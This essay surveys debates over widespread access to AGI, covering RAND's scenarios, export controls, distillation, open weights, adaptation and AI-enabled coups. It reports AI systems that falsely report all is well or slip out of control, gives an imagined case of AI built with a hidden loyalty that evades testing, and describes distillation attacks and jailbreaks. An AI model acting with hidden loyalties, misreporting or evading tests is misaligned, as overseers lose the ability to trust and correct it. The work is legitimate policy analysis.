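# Widespread access to AGI: parity between the United States and other states, and disruption by nonstate actors

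## What widespread access to AGI would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical technology that could perform any intellectual task humans can. It might become cheap and available to nearly anyone soon after it is first built. Which country built it first, a common question in writing on AGI and world politics, would then matter little. China, Russia and American allies would have systems as good as those of the United States, and so would nonstate actors such as corporations, criminal groups, political movements and individuals.

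The most direct account of such a world is "The Wild Frontier", one of eight imagined futures in a report from the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit American research organization. It takes up about two pages of *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025).

### How RAND built the scenario

Pavel and colleagues started from published work on AI and geopolitics, which they found short on theory, and supplemented it with statements from companies, journalists and technologists. They drafted scenarios, interviewed 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers, and revised the drafts based on the interviews. They took inspiration from assumption-based planning, an older RAND technique in which planners write down what a plan takes for granted and then watch for signposts, the early signs that an assumption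 is failing. They took it as given that AGI is possible and will be transformative.

Pavel and colleagues picked the scenarios for impact rather than likelihood, because even a small chance of catastrophe may call for preparation. Including "The Wild Frontier" in a RAND report therefore doesn't show that anyone at RAND thinks it probable. The 26 experts didn't endorse it either. The interviewers showed them an earlier set of futures, the closest of which was "Anarchy", in which nonstate actors harness AGI and the world turns "neomedieval", with weak states, fragmented societies and pervasive threats. Pavel and colleagues also acknowledge that most interviewees were AI specialists, which may have tilted the scenarios towards technical factors, and that the eight futures leave out many other possible ones.

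Two questions generate the eight. How many actors develop AGI? And who is more powerful afterwards than before?

| | United States gains power | US adversaries gain power | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race closely | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

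The grid has no column for parity between the United States and its adversaries. Pavel and colleagues considered an outcome in which both gain power relative to the rest of the world, but they included it in the first two columns because such growth often favours one side.

### How AGI gets out

In "The Wild Frontier" AGI can spread by several routes, and each depends on some feature of how developers build and run AI models.

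Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of data through large clusters of specialized chips, which adjust the model's parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The computing power used for this is called training compute, and the computing power used to run the finished model is called inference compute. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training did, but running a million copies at once takes a great many. The United States uses export controls, legal limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to certain countries, to limit rivals' access to both kinds of compute. In the scenario, those controls fail, other producers quickly learn to make the same chips, and the hardware becomes widely available.

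The weights are even easier to move, because they are a file. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it. Some developers publish the file, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone may then download, run and modify it, and the developer cannot take it back. Pavel and colleagues imagine very powerful models spreading in this way, or through theft. Open models already follow fairly closely behind frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put them less than a year behind the leading closed models.

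AGI might instead be cheap to copy. One existing method is distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers, and a rival can do it without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, drew more than 16 million exchanges from the company's Claude model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the three laboratories. Lichtenberg (2026), who reported the accusation for *Fortune*, placed it within a long-running dispute over what counts as fraud and what is ordinary industry practice. Distillation requires only a model's outputs, so even a company that keeps its weights fully secure can lose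 part of their value to someone with an account.

Pavel and colleagues offer two comparisons for this sort of spread. One is cyber operations, where many states and private groups can already damage networks around the world. The other is the American fear, after China's first nuclear test in the 1960s, that many more states would soon have the bomb. The nuclear comparison fits the scenario poorly, since most of that spread never happened and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. But *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), an earlier RAND paper by an overlapping team, argued that AI lacks the chokepoints on which nuclear nonproliferation relies. Pavel and colleagues are less sure of this in the 2025 report, where they treat export controls on chips as a measure that might still work.

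### What goes wrong

Once AGI is widely available, everybody uses it for their own ends. Corporations quickly automate labour to stay ahead of competitors, criminals mount sophisticated cyberattacks, and adversary states become aggressive. Political radicals also have AGI, but Pavel and colleagues do not say how the radicals use it.

Some of the damage occurs without malice. The leading developers try to keep artificial superintelligence (AI that far outperforms humans in every field) under control, but others who are more willing to take risks also build it and deploy dangerous models. People routinely give AGI tasks too complicated for any human to check. Some systems malfunction and damage critical infrastructure, or falsely report that all is well. Safety standards weaken as the number of developers grows, because each new developer may apply them badly or ignore them, and because competition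 rewards developers for moving quickly.

Pavel and colleagues are most concerned that these troubles could arrive together. The United States might have to confront some or all of them at once, which would tie up a good deal of its resources, and states in general would lose power to a broader set of actors. A government that could handle a wave of cyberattacks, or mass unemployment, or a military crisis in Asia might not handle all three in the same month. The scenario contains no estimate of how large any disruption would be or how much a government could bear. The crisis exercises that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential* are one way to study how much a government could bear.

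Not every danger that people associate with AGI gets worse when access widens. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, gave the US Senate a list drawn from a paper he wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd:

- a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a first cyber strike so complete that the victim cannot retaliate in kind;
- systemic shifts in the balance of power as militaries adopt AGI at scale;
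- nonexperts who can build dangerous weapons because AGI explains the steps to them;
- AGI that acts with enough autonomy to count as an independent actor, possibly beyond human control;
- instability during the race itself, when states may act on mistaken beliefs about how far along a rival is.

Wide access most affects the danger from nonexperts, and it increases the number of systems that could slip out of control. The wonder weapon is mainly a danger when one state has something that the others lack. In Pavel and colleagues' "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China risks war because it fears falling behind for good. They concede that this war would probably not happen if AGI had spread to many actors, although other tensions would follow.

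### Two other decentralized futures

In two of RAND's other scenarios several actors also develop AGI, and neither ends in chaos.

"Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" begins with companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all building AGI. Defensive military uses keep pace with offensive ones. American firms, universities and defence organizations adopt the technology quickly, while the American government and its allies deny adversaries the chips and data they need to exploit their own breakthroughs. Wide deployment at home also makes society more resilient, because people can defend against cyberattacks more cheaply. The comparison is with the internet, which spread first among American allies and reached everyone else later.

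In the "Cold War 2" scenario, AGI stays so expensive that only large firms and states can afford the data centres, chips and electricity it needs. The United States and China pull ahead of everyone else and end up with roughly equivalent systems, despite trying to deny each other resources. They compete to lock other countries into their own AGI, and autonomous weapons add to the risk of an accidental war around Taiwan and the South China Sea. Pavel and colleagues list this scenario among those in which US adversaries gain power, although they describe rough economic and military parity. That classification makes sense because the United States starts with a clear advantage and loses it.

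Compared with these two, "The Wild Frontier" depends on a few specific conditions. AGI must be cheap, or the small actors drop out and the world looks more like "Cold War 2". Controls on chips and models must fail, or the democracies keep their advantage. And defence must fall too far behind to protect societies from all the new attackers. If any of these conditions is not met, the result is a milder scenario, or at least a more familiar kind of danger.

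### Three claims in one story

"The Wild Frontier" combines three separate claims into a single chain of events: that access to AGI will spread, that equal access gives comparable capability, and that comparable capability among so many actors overwhelms states. One can accept the first claim and doubt the other two. It therefore helps to distinguish parity of access, which means being able to use AI systems as capable as the best American ones, from parity of power, which means being able to achieve as much with those systems, militarily, economically or politically.

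The experts whom RAND interviewed were unsure how widely access to AGI would spread, because nobody knew how much computing power, data, energy and skilled labour AGI would take. They also thought that policy could change the answer, through export controls, rules on who may do AI research, and the way governments allocate funding. Access also depends on what analysts call lag, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its appearance in a rival's model or an open-weight one. Someone with a model a year behind the frontier does not strictly have parity of access. That model may still be good enough for a criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers, though it may not be for an air force whose opponent has this year's best.

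Equal access to AGI would not guarantee equal capability. Suppose that two users have the same AGI, but one has enough chips to run a hundred copies and the other has enough to run a million. The second user has ten thousand times the workforce. Capability also depends on how well users can adopt the technology. Mitre told the Senate that, in the history of military innovation, being able to adopt a technology has mattered more than making the breakthrough first. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, makes a similar point about the United States and China. It argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence by applying it to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and that this could sometimes prove unworkable.

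This objection weakens the half of the scenario about rival states more than the half about small groups. China would have to be nearly as powerful as the United States to take away the American military edge, while a criminal gang can do serious harm with less than a thousandth of US capabilities.

Whether states would be overwhelmed depends largely on the offence–defence balance, meaning whether attacking is easier than defending when both sides have the same technology. Governments, hospitals and banks would have AGI too. In RAND's own coalition scenario, wide deployment makes society more resilient, which is nearly the reverse of what happens in "The Wild Frontier". Scenarios published by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, have a similar fork. AI progress hits a ceiling, smaller and cheaper models run locally, and the resulting decentralized era leads either to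 resilience and trust or to "decentralised mayhem", with cyberattacks and a public backlash. The parallel is loose because those systems fall short of AGI, but in both sets of scenarios wide access can lead to either outcome. The experts RAND interviewed leaned towards the bad one, and virtually all of them worried that society would not be resilient enough to absorb even an AGI that did what its makers intended.

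People dispute different parts of the scenario, which leads to three views of parity. The first is that the United States can and should prevent it by keeping its lead and restricting what others can get. Pavel and colleagues lend this some support by calling investment in American leadership a foundation of several favourable futures. The second is that governments should accept wide access and prepare for it, as the 2023 RAND paper urged in preferring resilience to strategies of denial alone. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) partly agree in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, which proposes a plan that aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. The third view, closest to that of CNAS, is that equal access would not bring equal power, because the chips, money and institutions that turn AGI into results would stay unequal.

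## The case for keeping a lead and restricting access

People who want to prevent parity worry about two kinds of user: rival governments, chiefly China's, and small groups anywhere that might use AGI to kill many people. A policy that holds back one may do little about the other. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rival states to restrain one another, since each could sabotage any project that threatened to give another state dominance. They reserve nonproliferation for "rogue actors", who might cause a catastrophe with AI systems skilled at hacking or virology. Anthropic goes further, arguing that the United States and its allies should stay well ahead of China in AI.

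### Why stay ahead of China

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two versions of that year. In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its export controls and its models are 12–24 months ahead of China's, so China doesn't match the models American companies release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, China puts them to use faster than the United States does, and cheap Chinese systems spread through poorer countries. Anthropic thinks the first version is achievable if policymakers act soon, but says only that locking in such a lead "may be possible".

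Anthropic mainly fears what an authoritarian government would do with the best models. Such governments have always needed human enforcers, which limits how far repression can reach, and powerful AI could do the enforcers' work. It could also shift the military balance quickly, because a government can deploy new targeting or hacking capabilities within weeks. Anthropic's example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. After Anthropic gave selected partners access in April 2026, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get deeper into American infrastructure. Even a few months' lead could therefore matter in cybersecurity, because it determines who finds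 vulnerabilities first.

Anthropic also expects a lead to make AI safer. It argues that when two sides are level, companies feel pressure to skip precautions and release first, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It adds that Chinese laboratories already take fewer precautions. By 2025, only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 model with a common jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

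A lead could also give democracies time to make AI safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that AI companies should slow down so that safety research can catch up. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. But he argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. On this view, a country that is six months ahead can slow down by up to six months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei repeats that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls.

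Anthropic has a commercial stake in this argument, since its proposals would hold back Chinese competitors. The argument could still be right, but some of its steps need more support. Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in models turns into military domination, and how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. One possibility is war, as in RAND's "Mushroom Cloud Computing" scenario.

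### The argument from the number of actors

The case for keeping AGI from small groups rests partly on arithmetic. Suppose that N actors have a dangerous technology and that each has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Any one actor then gets through the year without causing a catastrophe with probability 1 − p. If the actors are independent, the chance that all of them do so is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

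1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 10,000 actors has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.5% a year. Each actor looks very safe, since it would cause a catastrophe only once every 100,000 years on average. Together, though, they have an even chance of causing one within seven years and a 63% chance within ten. With nine such actors, the current number of nuclear states, the yearly risk would be less than 1 in 10,000. The 1 in 100,000 figure is only illustrative, because nobody knows the real probability for AGI.

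Real actors would not be independent, because many of them would run the same model and try the same methods. If the model's recipe for a virus doesn't work, it fails for everyone. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the technology can't cause a catastrophe at all, and a 10% chance that it can, in which case p is 1 in 10,000. The average p is still 1 in 100,000, but the risk in the first year falls to about 6.3%. The cumulative risk never rises above 10%, whereas with independent actors it approaches 100% over time.

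The formula also gives every actor the same p. If instead ten of the 10,000 actors each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rest had none, the yearly risk would be almost the same, about 9.6%. But cutting N would then reduce the risk only if it took access away from some of those ten, who would probably try hardest to get around any restriction.

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) hypothesizes that at some level of technological development, civilization will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns,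 the world can't reliably solve its coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that somebody will want to cause such destruction. One of his examples is a set of do-it-yourself biology tools that would let anyone with basic training kill millions. So many people could then use the tools this way that even a minuscule chance of each person doing so would be enough to make devastation likely.

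Bostrom argues that a general ability to stabilize a vulnerable world would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance. He offers the vulnerable world hypothesis as a new way to weigh the risks and benefits of ubiquitous surveillance or a unipolar world order, but he doesn't conclude that one country should keep a technological lead. Restricting access seems mild by comparison, because governments don't have to watch everybody if only a few actors have the technology. This holds only as long as the number of those actors stays small.

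### How each restriction is meant to work

The case for export controls rests on China's shortage of chips. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* quotes Amodei as arguing that China can't surpass American models without American chips, because better models take more computing power and China can make only a limited number of chips. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit with a podcast on AI, explains that China can't easily make its own because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced chip-making machines, and the Dutch and American governments block their sale to China. China also struggles to make enough of the very fast memory that AI chips need.

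The controls cover the sale of chips but not their remote use, which leaves a large loophole. A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips can rent them in a data centre abroad. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with their training data on hard drives in their suitcases. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 for a bill to close this loophole, but by May the Senate had not passed it. Anthropic wants the loophole closed, more money spent on catching smugglers, and tighter rules on chip-making equipment.

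Chip controls would achieve much less if a rival could steal a finished model, so supporters of a lead also want developers to protect their models' weights. Developers do this by giving few employees access to the weights, isolating the computers that store them, and monitoring for large outgoing data transfers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists stronger protection against model theft among the measures that Amodei backs. Good security hinders both criminals and states, though a foreign intelligence service is much harder to keep out than a gang.

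Guarding the weights does nothing to stop distillation. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that distillation closes about half the gap between American and Chinese models, much as having four times as many chips would. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that such large-scale copying is illegal. It also wants American laboratories to share information about attacks with one another and the government, which should make it harder for a copier blocked by one company to move to another. Chip controls also hinder distillation, because it takes a lot of computing power. According to Amodei, distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but can't make them equal or better. Stopping it would therefore lengthen China's lag.

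These measures do little about a criminal group that downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards. Limits on open release address this directly, but their supporters don't necessarily want a ban. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, denies that Anthropic has ever advocated banning open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants the government to require safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

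Amodei didn't sign an open letter by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that urged policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. One reason, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, is that he doubts broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears it helps attackers more, because a capable model might help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence against it would take years.

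Testing reduces this danger only if developers withhold models that fail, and American law can't require that of a laboratory in Beijing. Amodei's solution is again chip controls, because they hamper the training of models outside American jurisdiction. His plan against nonstate actors therefore depends heavily on the same measure as his plan against China.

### The nuclear comparison

The history of nuclear weapons offers supporters of restriction some encouragement. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Fewer than 15 have them even today, partly because of policy. The United States promised to defend allies that went without the bomb and pressured governments that seemed to want one, and most countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

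But physics is much of the reason nuclear weapons have not spread further. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large and conspicuous plants to produce. Inspectors can weigh the material, and if somebody steals it, the owner has less. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and a battery. The policies of the 1960s would presumably have been hopeless in that world. Model weights are more like that recipe than like plutonium. A copy costs almost nothing, the owner still has the original and may not notice the theft, and a single leak can supply the whole world.

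Chips are a better match for fissile material, since they are physical, very hard to make, and dependent on a handful of suppliers. Unlike plutonium, though, they are sold to consumers and can be rented over the internet. In 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI work. These cards are normally used for gaming and design, and they fall just under the limits in the export rules. Countries also have more reason to want AGI than nuclear weapons, because a country can have good hospitals and a growing economy without nuclear weapons but might fall behind in both without AGI. The comparison therefore gives some support to controls on who can train the next frontier model, but very little reason to expect that a model will stay contained once its weights are out.

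### How large a lead is enough

If restrictions mostly gain time, their supporters should be able to say how much they need. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before they would be comfortable with slowing down. She wrote in the newsletter *ChinaTalk* in December 2026 that none of them had a clear answer. They seemed to assume that a larger lead is always better, and Amodei wants the lead to be "as large as possible".

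Qian suspects that no lead would satisfy people who fear China is catching up, because their fear doesn't depend on the measured gap. Evaluations over the previous year consistently showed Chinese models behind, but people kept finding other signs that China was about to close the gap, such as its talent, data or electricity. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI. Widening the gap also poses a problem for Amodei, because one obvious way to do it is to speed up American AI, including by letting AI build its own successors, which is the process he most wants to slow.

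There may not be a single lead in AI. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, argues in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that a lead depends on who is using the model and for what. China is ahead for someone who needs to run a capable model on their own machines without the developer's permission, because an open Chinese model allows this and a closed American one doesn't.

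Supporters of a lead can reply to Qian that its size should depend on what the time is for. If safety research needs the extra year or two that Amodei mentions, and American companies must slow down alone, they need a lead at least that long, which matches the 12–24 months that Anthropic thinks possible. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China only about six to seven months behind now, roughly half the one-year minimum. This reply is reasonable, but it isn't quite the one Anthropic gives. Its 2028 paper presents 12–24 months as a lead that good policy could secure, not as the point at which companies should start to slow down.

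The *ChinaTalk* analysis also questions whether each month of caution shortens the American lead by a month. It compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, because they distil American models, adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, and pick up ideas from published research. It estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If American laboratories held each new model back for six more months of testing, Chinese laboratories would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might barely change. Limits on the computing power that American companies may use would shrink the lead, though probably not eliminate it.

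If this is right, the United States could begin to slow down well before it was 12 months ahead, which supports Qian's position as much as Amodei's. But holding back releases would not give Amodei everything he wants, because capabilities would keep growing inside the laboratories, where he also sees danger.

The margin for error remains hard to settle. The tests might miss something, a spy might steal the weights, or self-improving AI might progress so fast that old estimates of the gap mean little. Each is a fair reason to want a few more months, and there is no natural point at which to stop adding months. To answer Qian, a government would have to announce in advance the gap at which it would slow its own companies down and how it would measure that gap.

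## The case for accepting wide access

There are two separate arguments for accepting wide access to AGI. The first is that nobody can stop the spread for long, so governments should put their effort into preparing for it. The second is that wide access is better than letting one government or company keep AGI to itself, which would give it too much power. Both arguments lead people to oppose strict controls, so they are easy to confuse. But if someone invented a cheap and harmless way to stop AI from spreading, only people who hold the second view would have much reason to oppose it.

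### Why restriction gets harder with time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that nonproliferation is the wrong goal, especially over more than a couple of years. She accepts most of the case for restriction, including that AI may make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people will try, and that one successful attack could kill thousands or millions. But she doesn't accept that governments must therefore keep such AI out of circulation indefinitely. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose to do this by tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights, and building safeguards into the models. Toner thinks each of these measures may be useful.

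Her reason is that a policy can target either the frontier or a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid. Training at the frontier takes more computing power every year, so a regulator can look for the largest clusters of chips. The first model to reach a fixed capability may be extremely expensive, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing power to train in 2020, and two years later another company, Mosaic, claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required.

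Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Even the real nuclear regime, which can rely on a physical bottleneck, was burdensome. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* lists an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy, and military confrontation among the burdens.

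None of this counts against chip controls aimed at China. Toner says export controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight graphics chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. Amodei's plans against China and against nonstate actors both depend on chip controls, and the same reasoning would weaken his plan against nonstate actors more.

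### What to do with the time

Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer. During that gap, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* predicts that the result will look more like fraud prevention than nuclear nonproliferation. Banks assume that criminals have computers and make theft harder, rather than trying to keep computers away from them.

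Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to sort the possible preparations. They follow a harm through five stages: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it in a harmful way, the attempt succeeds, and the success has wider effects. Restrictions act on the first two stages. Adaptation takes those as given and acts on the other three. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping that one of them will give away a password. The company has three chances to limit the harm:

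- it can avoid the attack by making its employees' contact details hard to find;
- it can defend against the attack by training staff to spot such emails and letting very few of them open sensitive files;
- it can remedy a successful attack by having planted false documents among the real ones, so that a buyer can't trust what the thief is selling.

Climate policy has the same division, with some money going to cutting emissions and some to adapting to a warmer climate. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. They want adaptation to AI to complement controls on it, not replace them. They offer their examples as illustrations and don't estimate how well any of them would work.

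### One capability, from warning to exposure

The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview illustrates how a buffer might work. The buffer had begun by April 2026, when Anthropic's partners got access to the model. Suppose an open-weight model with the same ability appears eight months later, which would fit the *International AI Safety Report*'s estimate that open models were less than a year behind.

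Partners such as the makers of Firefox get the first warning, and they can fix their own software. Operators of power grids, hospitals and water systems are in a worse position because they mostly run software that other people wrote. Somebody has to warn them and help them change how they work. Toner suggests a very large training effort for these operators, and incentives for security companies to build each new frontier capability into defensive products before attackers can get it. Bernardi and colleagues propose networks through which operators tell one another about signs of an attack.

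Software gets safer fastest when its maker still supports it and updates it automatically, because users don't have to do anything. Operators can also take measures that don't depend on finding every flaw, such as installing backup power in hospitals and practicing how to restart an electricity grid. These measures also help with ordinary failures, so the money isn't wasted if an attack never comes.

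Much will still be exposed when the eight months are up. Some equipment no longer gets updates, or its owner can't switch it off long enough to install one. A small hospital may have no security staff. The frontier model will also have missed some flaws. And the open model may become more dangerous after its release if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking. Defenders will still have a newer model than the attackers and can keep using it to find flaws first. Toner thinks this helps in some cases, but she doesn't want to rely on it. Even after the defenders' model finds a flaw, attackers can exploit it until every operator has installed the fix.

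### Whether the time is long enough

In cybersecurity a few months can do a lot. Biology and heavy infrastructure are harder, because a vaccine or a new generation of control equipment can take years. A little arithmetic shows the problem. Let D be the time that a defence takes to put in place, L the lag between frontier and widely available models, and F the warning that forecasters can give before the capability reaches the frontier at all. If work starts at the moment of the warning, society is exposed for

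D − F − L

or not at all, if the result is zero or less. With a defence that takes 36 months, a lag of 8 months and a year's warning, people would be exposed for 16 months. These numbers are invented, but a delay of six months in the release of open models would cut the exposure to ten months, and so would six more months of warning.

Toner supports limited delays, including the current practice of keeping new frontier models private for months or years before open equivalents appear. She also supports uplift trials, in which a company measures how much its model helps people with a dangerous task compared with the tools they would otherwise use. In 2025 she thought it was already clear that models able to help novices create known pathogens were coming, since OpenAI had described its own models as close to that point. She therefore thought the buffer for that capability had begun and that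 governments should already have been using it.

Some biological defences also work without anyone knowing which pathogen is coming. Governments can stockpile masks, monitor for outbreaks, and require companies that make DNA to screen orders. Screening is a form of avoidance that acts on materials, so it works equally well whether an attacker has an open model or a closed one. Toner, who says she is not a biosecurity expert, also lists broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and a universal flu vaccine. Her reply to the objection is convincing for masks and DNA screening, which mostly need money and rules, but much less so for the drugs, which need scientific breakthroughs that nobody can promise by a certain date.

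Adaptation can also be slow for reasons unrelated to science. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Toner concedes that a buffer may be too short or the necessary changes too difficult, and that she would be pessimistic about our chances if several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and geopolitical turmoil. "The Wild Frontier" describes roughly that situation. Toner claims only that preparing is a better use of effort than trying to maintain permanent control.

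Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays, includes a proposal that falls between the two camps. It predicts an intermediate period in which only the most capable models would make much difference to malicious actors, and it calls for international standards to prolong that period while society becomes more resilient. Under one possible standard, getting a dangerous capability out of a closed model should cost more than acquiring it some other way, and a developer whose model fails this test should have to give notice before releasing it. The treaty against biological weapons is an imperfect precedent. The Soviet Union flagrantly violated it, though the norm seems at least to have slowed the weapons' spread to minor states and nonstate groups.

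Toner would probably accept much of this, since she finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when she presses them, want delays of only a year or two. So the two sides disagree mainly about what a government should do once the delay ends.

### Riding out a rival's progress

These preparations are mostly for attacks by criminals and terrorists. The AGI Rideout strategy applies a similar idea to states. Frelinger and Mueller think an all-out race is dangerous because each side expects the first state with AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder for an adversary to disrupt and to develop ways of countering AI-enabled weapons that change quickly. Their inspiration is the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. One well-known example is the missile force that can survive a surprise attack, which leaves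 an enemy with little to gain from launching one.

Frelinger and Mueller want a plan that avoids disaster whatever course AI takes and leaves later American leaders with as many options as possible. They don't predict parity, but such a plan becomes more attractive if rivals can't hold each other back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to restrain rivals. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher doubts that the threat is credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to strike. If this is right, each government has to plan for a rival that gets AGI.

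Resilience might even decide who benefits most from AGI. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries should care about AI's net benefits, meaning its gains minus the harm from accidents and misuse. Suppose one country gets AGI two years before another, each gains 100 units a year from it, and the first loses 40 of them to disruption while the second loses only 10. The first is 120 units ahead when the second starts, but the gap shrinks by 30 a year, so the second catches up after four years. These figures are made up, but Jackson argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could have this effect. The example assumes the yearly gains stay equal. If the first country used its AGI to build better AGI, its gains could grow faster than its losses, and the second might never catch up.

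### Why a monopoly might be worse than parity

The second argument for wide access is that keeping AGI in too few hands is dangerous. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, notes that even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. AI that could replace them would remove this limit on power. The report identifies three ways this could lead to a coup. AI systems in the army or government might openly put one leader's orders above the law. They might be secretly loyal to somebody, such as the head of the company that built them. Or a few people might have exclusive access to AI that outperforms the best human experts at hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

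Parity matters most for preventing a small group from taking over a country. If everyone had access to AGI, a takeover would still be hard, because others could use the same tools to stop it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect access to narrow instead, because rising training costs drive out smaller developers, a company whose AI can do AI research may pull far ahead, and governments may merge projects for security. Access could also narrow within a company once its executives no longer need the human researchers who use the best models every day.

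One of their imagined cases combines all three dangers. The US government puts frontier AI into a single project, whose director gradually replaces the staff with AI systems that answer only to him. He has them build a hidden loyalty to himself into every later system. The army's tests miss it because nobody outside the project has AI good enough to detect it. Eventually his robots surround the White House. A second project of equal ability might have exposed him much earlier.

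This is a problem for people who want one country to have the largest possible lead, because whoever seized power there would inherit the lead. Forethought warns that people who staged a coup in the leading AI country could end up controlling the rest of the world. Anthropic's fear of an authoritarian government with the best AI therefore applies to the United States too, if its government could become authoritarian.

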